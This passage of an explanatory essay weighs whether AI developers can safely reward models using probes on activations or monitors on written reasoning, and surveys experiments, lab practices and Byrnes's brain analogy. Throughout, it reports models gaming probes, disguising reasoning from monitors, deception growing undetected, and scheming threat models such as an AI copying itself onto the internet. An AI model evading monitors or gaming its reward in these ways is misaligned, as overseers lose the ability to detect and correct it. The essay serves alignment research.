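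The representation may have shifted as well. In this project the probe's weights stayed fixed, but the students regularly replaced the model it read with the latest version, so changes in the activations could affect later scores. To test for a shift, they added the probe's direction to the activations and checked whether the answers changed. Before training on the probe, adding this direction had no more effect than adding a random one. After training, accuracy was 8 points higher with the probe's direction than with a random one.

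They take this as a sign that training had made the direction part of how the model works. But the test used only about 100 problems, so an 8-point difference could easily be chance. At twice the strength, the probe's direction did 5 points worse than a random one.

The project also tried two safer ways of using the probe. In the first, the reward was the probe's score multiplied by the program's verdict, which is 1 for a correct answer and at most 0.1 for a wrong one, so a wrong answer could earn no more than 0.1 even with a perfect probe score. In the second, the probe selected four of every eight attempts for the model to learn from, and the program still scored them. Neither method led to a collapse. Accuracy on the first answer was 2.8 and 1.5 points higher, respectively, than with the program's verdict alone, though both gains could be due to chance.

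These remedies need a program that can recognise a correct answer. Yeung and Ramaswamy argue that the remedies matter even more for tasks without such a program, like open conversation. But in those tasks the remedies would have nothing reliable to multiply by or score with, so a developer would first have to obtain some trustworthy labels.

### Why did the results differ?

A more accurate detector is not always a safer reward. Detection rates had a large effect in Cundy and Gleave's experiment, but the students' probe failed with an AUROC of 0.98. Both probes had been tested on text from before the new training, which then produced a different kind of text in both experiments. The safety of the reward seems to depend on how the probe performs on the responses that the training encourages, which is hard to measure in advance.

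The experiments also rewarded different things. The simulated labeller scored an undetected lie twice as high as the truth, so evading the detector was the best strategy by design. Gemma gained nothing from an invented fact in itself, and ratings for legibility and relevance limited what else it could write to get a good score from the probe. Reducing sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, may be a similar case. Cundy and Gleave cite earlier work that reduced it by using a probe to choose among several responses. The students' model had no incentive to be wrong either, but the probe was the only part of its reward that favoured being right.

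Different penalties for drifting from the original model could explain part of the difference. Cundy and Gleave normally set the penalty's weight, β, at 0.1, while the students used 0.001. The rewards and models also differed, so these numbers are only roughly comparable, but the students' penalty was probably too weak to restrain the model much. A strong penalty also limits useful learning, and Cundy and Gleave doubt that it would be practical for the most advanced models, whose developers have been using lower and lower values.

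None of the three experiments passed gradients through a probe, so they provide little evidence about shifted representations. Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that a probe is safer the less "gradient access" the model has to it, by which they mean how much the score influences the reward. Their model received the score as a plain number, so the collapse shows that keeping gradients out of the probe closes one route to gaming but is not enough to prevent it, because the model's outputs can still change.

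None of the experiments retrained the probe during reinforcement learning either. In the students' project, new labels for orderly but wrong solutions could have trained the probe not to rate solutions as correct just because they were orderly. This would resemble the ground-truth signal that keeps correcting a thought assessor in Byrnes's account of the brain. But retraining requires new labels, and the model could then exploit another weakness in the new probe. Prasad and colleagues suggest the less demanding compromise of using a resource-intensive checker whenever the probe's confidence is low. That would have helped little in the students' project, because the probe's confidence was highest when it was being fooled.

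### Penalties on written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) likens this text to the model's activations because both may contain signs of an intention to misbehave that the reward discourages the model from showing in its final answer. A monitor can read the reasoning without a probe, but developers must also decide here whether to base rewards on what the monitor finds.

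In a 2025 experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues, as Cundy and Gleave describe it, a monitor read a model's reasoning during reinforcement learning and penalised plans to exploit flaws in the task. The reasoning changed so that it no longer triggered the monitor, and some of the exploitation continued. Written reasoning is an output, so this is a case of a model's output changing in response to a monitor's penalty. Unlike Cundy and Gleave, Baker and colleagues used the true labels only to evaluate the result, not to train the monitor.

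Developers have since penalised or rewarded models' reasoning by accident. OpenAI reported that automated graders had seen the reasoning of several models during training, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear sign that the reasoning had become less useful to monitors, but could not rule out effects harder to measure. An outside review agreed with most of the analysis (Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*).

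Anthropic has had the same problem more than once. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8% of the reasoning to the reward function while Anthropic was training its Mythos model. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed a much smaller amount of Opus 4.6's reasoning, mostly near the end of its training.

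OpenAI's finding suggests that a limited amount of accidental grading need not do visible damage. This is compatible with Baker's result, because an accidental grader may score the reasoning for something other than misbehaviour, and so put little pressure on the signs a monitor looks for. OpenAI's *evaluating chain of thought monitorability* also found that reinforcement learning at the scale of current leading models did not seem to make reasoning much harder to monitor. The company still expects that enough direct pressure on the reasoning would make it harder to monitor.

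### What laboratories do now

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning that recommend hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the aim is to stop models from learning to evade monitors that read this reasoning. The guidelines also recommend penalising models that exploit flaws in their training tasks, so graders have to judge this from what a model does.

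OpenAI uses its models' activations as an alarm rather than as a reward. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that inspect the activations at every token a model writes while training with tools. The classifiers pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning for signs such as data theft or attempts to bypass safeguards. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

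By November 2026, OpenAI was also checking, during training and again before release, how well monitors could detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It had agreed to let four outside organisations examine its work. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that researchers from one of them, Goodfire, will analyse models during training runs to help with debugging and alignment.

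Even when a probe is kept out of the reward, developers select models partly by its reading if they respond to an alarm by changing the training and trying again until the alarm stays silent. This selection pressure is much weaker than a reward on every response, because it involves a handful of decisions instead of many thousands of scored attempts. Developers can investigate what caused an alarm before they decide what to change, and keep a second probe that plays no part in those decisions. Cundy and Gleave recommend a separate monitor of this kind for anyone who trains with a lie detector.

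## Do human brains show that rewards on internal states can work?

Many AI safety researchers would keep every probe out of training, rather than hold just one in reserve. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the usual reason in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argues that training against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, proposes a rule in his 2025 essay *The Most Forbidden Technique* that developers may train on a model's output, but never on the process behind it or on any technique for inspecting that process. Developers need the technique to detect misbehavior, and training on it teaches the model to defeat it.

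Byrnes quotes both passages in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) and agrees with them, but he thinks that human brains contain rewards of the forbidden kind. Someone who hears that a friend abroad is ill feels bad without seeing or hearing the friend, so the innate reward must depend on activity inside a learned model of the world. Yet most people still care about absent friends. If Byrnes is right, evolution produced a way to reward thoughts without making the brain's readings of them unreliable, and AI developers might be able to copy it.

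### Why anyone would reward thoughts

In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes describes a problem with rewarding only behaviour. He calls a reward function behaviourist if it depends only on externally visible actions or the state of the world, as almost all reward functions in AI research do. Such a function cannot distinguish "don't steal" from "don't get caught stealing", because it punishes thefts that someone notices and rewards profitable thefts that nobody notices. It therefore consistently favours following the rules unless breaking them is safe. Byrnes expects a sufficiently capable AI trained this way to scheme, cooperating while it looks for a chance to, for example, copy itself onto the internet and gather power there.

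Developers can set traps for an AI by staging fake opportunities to misbehave and punishing it whenever it takes one. Byrnes recommends this as a check but doubts that it would change what the AI wants, because the AI would learn to recognise traps instead. Similarly, a prisoner who has been caught escaping and punished several times still wants to leave, and will do so if a riot later leaves the front door open.

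Byrnes points out that game-playing programs already learn rules with exceptions. In Pac-Man, for example, touching a ghost is bad except when the ghosts turn blue. Learning might therefore settle on "follow the rules unless nobody is looking", even though "follow the rules" seems simpler.

One critic in the comments thought the conclusion was too strong. They argued that monitors need only be good enough that the AI cannot systematically exploit them, and that if each reward covers only a short stretch of time, a slow bid for power would not be rewarded. Byrnes answered that people make plans much longer than their history of rewards. His ten-year-old son, for example, has a thirty-year career plan. He added that his claim is about what an AI would want, not whether it would succeed. A child who enjoys climbing trees may sincerely want to go into space, and that desire is harder to prevent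 than the trip. He also wrote in 2025 that language models still got most of their abilities from predicting text, so the argument applied mainly to later systems.

A reward on thoughts could discourage misdeeds that nobody would detect. *Reward Function Design* contrasts an AI that goes unpunished for its secret misdeeds with Byrnes, who would refuse to destroy the unseen aliens because the thought alone would be punishment enough. Curiosity, which rewards an agent for meeting something new, is also a reward on internal states because it depends on what the agent already knows, but Byrnes thinks it makes an AI harder to align with human intentions.

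### A loop that does not close

Byrnes's defence depends on a separation between beliefs and desires. People can expect things they do not want and want things they do not expect. On his account, different parts of the brain store the two, and different signals change them. As a simplification, he treats desire as a linear function of belief. If b is a list of numbers for the beliefs active in a thought, and w is a list of learned weights, the value of the thought is

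V = w·b

Reward changes w, while errors in predicting the world change how the brain arrives at b. An innate circuit can therefore detect from b that a friend is suffering and trigger a punishment, which will change how much the person wants that outcome. Byrnes says "the loop doesn't close" because the punishment will not directly change what b looks like when a friend suffers.

*AGI Ruin* contains half of this idea. Yudkowsky observes that failed predictions correct a wrong belief, but nothing comparable corrects a wrong goal. He concludes that a system's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its good intentions. Byrnes uses the same asymmetry to argue that beliefs stay accurate enough for an innate circuit to read them, though his scheme doesn't protect desires in the same way.

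The defence thus requires that the brain keep beliefs separate from desires, that prediction alone train the beliefs, and that the reward function have some way to read them. It also helps that the brain's predictor of other people stops learning when nobody is present, so their absence cannot train it to stop responding. A developer can add a probe to read a language model's beliefs, but those beliefs are not kept separate from its desires, because reinforcement learning changes the same connections that hold its knowledge. Byrnes therefore still considers it "almost definitely a very bad idea" to train language models by rewarding their internal states. He makes one exception, for interpretability thorough enough to detect any bad thought, but considers that a long shot.

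A reader suggested using gradient routing, which confines a training signal to chosen connections, so that the probe's reward would change only the connections responsible for desires. The reader did not know whether language models have such connections, or whether a model built to have them would perform as well as others.

The contrast between brains and language models is smaller than Byrnes suggests. When a probe's score is only a number in the reward, training does not directly push a language model to disguise what the probe reads either. But rewarding one response changes connections that produce the activations for every other response, so the model can develop new ways of hiding that were never rewarded. In the brain as Byrnes describes it, reward does not change the corresponding connections.

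### Plans that happen to escape

A week after publishing the defence, Byrnes added a correction. Suppose an agent has an honest plan, a deceptive plan that sets off an alarm, and a deceptive plan that does not. Training does not push the agent to invent the third plan, but if the plan comes up by chance and is rewarded, it becomes more common. A partly hidden plan might also earn a partial reward, so the agent could reach a fully hidden plan in small steps.

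Even a small share of undetectable deception can grow to outnumber honesty. Suppose 49% of the agent's plans are honest, 50% are deceptive and detectable, and 1% are deceptive and undetectable. The alarm soon eliminates the detectable ones, and the probe then looks excellent because about 98% of the plans that pass are honest. But suppose hidden deception earns slightly more reward than honesty, so that each round of training makes it 1.5 times as common relative to honest plans. After ten rounds, the ratio has grown by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and hidden deception outnumbers honesty. If there had been no hidden plans at the start, there would still be none, because multiplying zero by 1.5 gives zero.

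Byrnes's remaining claim is that reward can strengthen a hidden plan but cannot directly create one, because the plan has to come from a world-model that reward does not shape. This is a real difference from a language model, but the protection it offers may weaken as the world-model becomes more capable. Inventing plans is a large part of what a world-model does, so a more capable one will supply more plans, including more that happen to escape detection.

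In Cundy and Gleave's lie-detector experiment, the detector read a frozen copy of the model, so the loop was open in that respect. Yet with a weak detector, most of the trained model's responses were deceptive. A brain differs in many ways from a model that gets a score for every reply it tries, but the experiment makes it hard to believe that an open loop is enough by itself.

### Faking sincerity

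Seth Herd asked why the argument against behaviourist rewards would not apply equally to rewards on thoughts. If the reading of thoughts is imperfect, the reward still teaches the agent to "follow the rules unless you can get away with it", and getting away with it now includes faking the internal signature of sincerity. Developers would have to hope that the agent generalised in the simpler and more honest way, and kept doing so after it understood itself well enough to know how to fool the reading. Herd still considered rewards on thoughts an improvement on rewards for behaviour alone.

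Byrnes partly agreed. He accepted that the pessimistic argument holds for at least some rewards on internal states, giving curiosity as an example, and said he hoped to write about whether it holds for others. The 2026 defence is a partial answer. If rewards can't change an agent's beliefs, they can't gradually turn its picture of a suffering friend into a picture of a contented one. But the correction about hidden plans supports much of Herd's argument.

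People are a poor test of the rest of his objection. Hardly anyone knows that their hypothalamus might contain a circuit for sympathy, and nobody knows exactly what activity would satisfy it, so a person who gets round it does so by trial and error. An AI that could study its own probes and connections might plan the evasion in advance. Human compassion usually survives, but that is very weak evidence about whether an artificial version would survive such planning.

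### How robust is compassion?

One reader proposed a simpler explanation of the human case: the brain's reading of other people is very robust because an accurate idea of what others feel is useful for so much else. Byrnes disagreed. He does not think the reading is especially robust even with the separation, and thinks it would be hopeless without the separation. He argued that usefulness protects the knowledge of what others feel, but that the failure Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz describe would leave this knowledge intact. The person would still understand that a friend was in pain, but the innate circuit would not respond.

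His main example is a speculative theory of autism. He suggests that many autistic adults have such strong innate reactions to other people, such as to eye contact, that from early childhood they learn to direct their attention to avoid triggering them. In his account, they may know that someone is angry, and some become better than average at predicting other people, but they don't have the immediate gut reaction. He gives no measurements, and many researchers would explain autism differently. The example illustrates the failure he has in mind but is weak evidence that it occurs.

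A reader of *Social drives 2* described something similar from their own life. As a child they had been overwhelmed by distress at others' suffering, but as an adult they felt little of it. Byrnes compared this to a park visitor who is bothered by litter and may pick up one piece, but will go and sit somewhere else if there is a dumpster's worth. On this view, the more painful sympathy is, the more likely a person is to shut others out instead of helping. He then asked why, if people can learn to do this, so few seem to.

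That question matters for his own theory, because looking away is nearly always easier than helping. In *Social drives 1* he says the real puzzle is why anyone ever pays attention to a suffering friend. He offers several answers. People enjoy imagining that others see them as compassionate. Anxiety holds their attention on the problem, even against their will. Love, and a more general drive to think about other people, may also keep them involved.

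If those answers are right, compassion lasts partly because other drives stop people from escaping it, and not only because beliefs are separate from desires. A language model with a single honesty probe has no equivalent of these other drives. They also restrain sympathy when it works as designed. For example, a reward for believing that one's friends are happy would favour slipping an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink. Byrnes thinks people mostly recoil from this because they care how it would look to others.

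It is also uncertain whether reward leaves beliefs unchanged. Another reader of the 2026 defence could imagine an arrangement like Byrnes's for spatial tasks, in which the brain tracks an object in a model of its surroundings and rewards itself for moving it. The reader doubted that anything similar exists for caring about other minds. Scott Alexander has suggested that reward leaks into perception. If he is right, reward affects beliefs directly. Even if he is wrong, reward can still influence beliefs through attention, and dehumanisation could begin that way.

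### What hiding costs

Several people have taken positions between a ban and Byrnes's hopes. One is that the danger varies with how easily a model can represent the same thing in a form the probe misses.

Let g be what a model gains by misbehaving instead of behaving well, λ the penalty when a probe detects it, and e the loss in general performance from disguising the relevant activity. Open misbehaviour is worth g − λ, disguised misbehaviour g − e, and good behaviour 0. Good behaviour is the best option only if g is smaller than both λ and e. If g is 3 and e is 1, disguised misbehaviour is worth 2, whatever the penalty. If e is 4 instead, it is worth −1, and any penalty above 3 makes good behaviour the best option.

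This would explain why some properties are more dangerous to train on than others. A model that has learned to avoid being shut down can go on pursuing almost any goal, so g may be very large, whereas it gains little from inventing a date in a biography. e may be very small for a simple probe, which reads one direction in the activations, because the model may be able to shift a little in another direction very easily. Disguising something that the model uses in all its reasoning should be much harder. One reader of Byrnes's essay expected training to favour real improvements over needless complications of this kind, but granted that a model might spread the information across many layers, where a simple probe could not find it.

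The human case fits the formula fairly well. A person who could no longer tell whether a friend was upset would do badly in most social situations, so e is high for the belief. Looking away from the friend has almost no downside. We would therefore expect people to keep the knowledge and lose the reaction, which is the pattern Byrnes describes.

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argues in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) that training tends to find the easiest change that improves the score. A probe therefore has to be extremely robust if defeating it is the only way to do a task well, but if there is also a harmless way, defeating the probe only has to be harder than learning the harmless way.

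Nanda does not know whether developers should use such methods on their most advanced models, but he thinks it would be a clear mistake not to find out. All training rewards some stand-in for what developers want, and he sees no reason in principle why behaviour should always be safe to reward and internal activity never. Internal activity might also reveal things that behaviour cannot, such as whether a model acted well only because it detected that someone was watching. He expected engineering difficulties to keep leading companies from adopting the methods soon. A commenter disagreed, and estimated that adding a probe's score to the reward would take a few days.

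Nanda worries more about probes that developers keep retraining than about frozen ones. A new probe can probably still read a model trained against a frozen one, but repeated retraining may leave a model that no probe can read. In Byrnes's account, though, the brain's predictor of other people is retrained every time someone walks into the room. If Nanda is right about language models and Byrnes is right about people, something must keep the brain from becoming unreadable, and the separation of beliefs from desires is the obvious candidate.

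*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* illustrates the effect of repetition with a robot that dislikes anger. The robot measures activity in each person's amygdala, a brain area involved in emotion, and removes people with high readings. If it did this throughout human evolution, people would end up as angry as ever, with the anger somewhere the robot didn't measure. If it did so only once, the remaining people would be calmer, because until then the amygdala had been a reliable sign of anger. The essay applies this to AI training and criticises laboratories for training a model to be helpful and honest before training it for capability, because the later training can then work around the earlier lessons.

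### Detectors held in reserve

The most common reason for caution is that developers need some way to check their work. A commenter on Nanda's essay set this out in steps. Developers who have trained on a model's behaviour can still check its written reasoning, and if they have trained on that too, they can check its activations. If they then train on the activations and the signs of misbehaviour disappear, they have nothing left to check, so they cannot tell whether the model has stopped misbehaving or is hiding it better.

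Suppose 70% of training runs produce a well-behaved model, 20% produce a bad one that a reserved detector catches, and 10% produce a bad one that it misses. A developer who throws away every model that fails and starts again from scratch will eventually release a good model with probability

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.1) = 87.5%

and a bad one the rest of the time. Training on the detector instead is an improvement only if fewer than 12.5% of the resulting models misbehave undetected. That is a demanding standard when the training itself rewards going undetected. Holding the detector in reserve has a small price too, since discarding the failures raises the share of undetected bad models from 10% to 12.5%.

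Nanda replies that he doubts interpretability is good enough yet to serve as the final check, because there is no lie detector he trusts. He also objects to treating it as one technique that either survives or breaks, since training against a simple probe might leave more complex probes, or a probe for a different concept, still working. The commenter answered that companies under pressure will assume a method doesn't cause obfuscation unless someone has already shown that it does. Both arguments seem right, and both suggest that a developer who trains on one reading should know in advance which other readings are likely to fail with it, and keep some that are unlikely to.

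### An experiment that would tell the views apart

Byrnes says in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* that his ideas about social instincts need maps of the brain's wiring and other experimental data. Nobody can yet record from the neuron groups he proposes. But an experiment could test the separation he relies on by rewarding people for reacting less strongly to someone else's discomfort.

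Volunteers would first have to care about a stranger. USC Dornsife reports that psychologists there did this by linking the stranger's happiness to a reward for the volunteer, and that the concern outlasted the rewards. The volunteers would then watch the stranger in mild discomfort while researchers recorded the volunteers' sweating and heart rate. Half would earn money whenever these reactions fell. To control for ordinary habituation, each of the others would get the same payments as a partner in the first group, regardless of their own reactions. Everyone would have to keep looking at the stranger's face and regularly say how the stranger felt.

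Before the payments began, the researchers would use brain scans to train a decoder, the equivalent of a probe, to detect from activity in each volunteer's cortex whether the stranger was suffering. Afterwards they would test the old decoder and train a new one. If Byrnes is right, the paid volunteers may react less, but their answers will stay accurate and the old decoder will work as well as it does in the other group. If the reward also changes beliefs, the old decoder should get worse in the paid group only. A working new decoder would then show that the representation had moved, as Nanda expects after training against a frozen probe. If the new decoder failed too, while the volunteers still answered correctly, the brain would have become harder to read in the way Yudkowsky warns about. And if the paid volunteers' reactions hardly fell, the reader who thought compassion was simply robust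 would more likely be right.

Brain scans average over many neurons and could miss small changes, so finding a clear shift would be more informative than finding none. A matching experiment on language models would be easier. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same task with the same probe, but have the probe read a frozen copy in one case and the changing model in the other. When Zhao and colleagues compared frozen and changing scorers for confidence, the frozen one was easier to game, so Byrnes's prediction could well fail. If the two models deceived the probe equally often, keeping reward away from the representation would add little, and Herd's objection would stand. If deception were much rarer with the frozen copy, it would be worth trying to build models that learn beliefs and desires separately.
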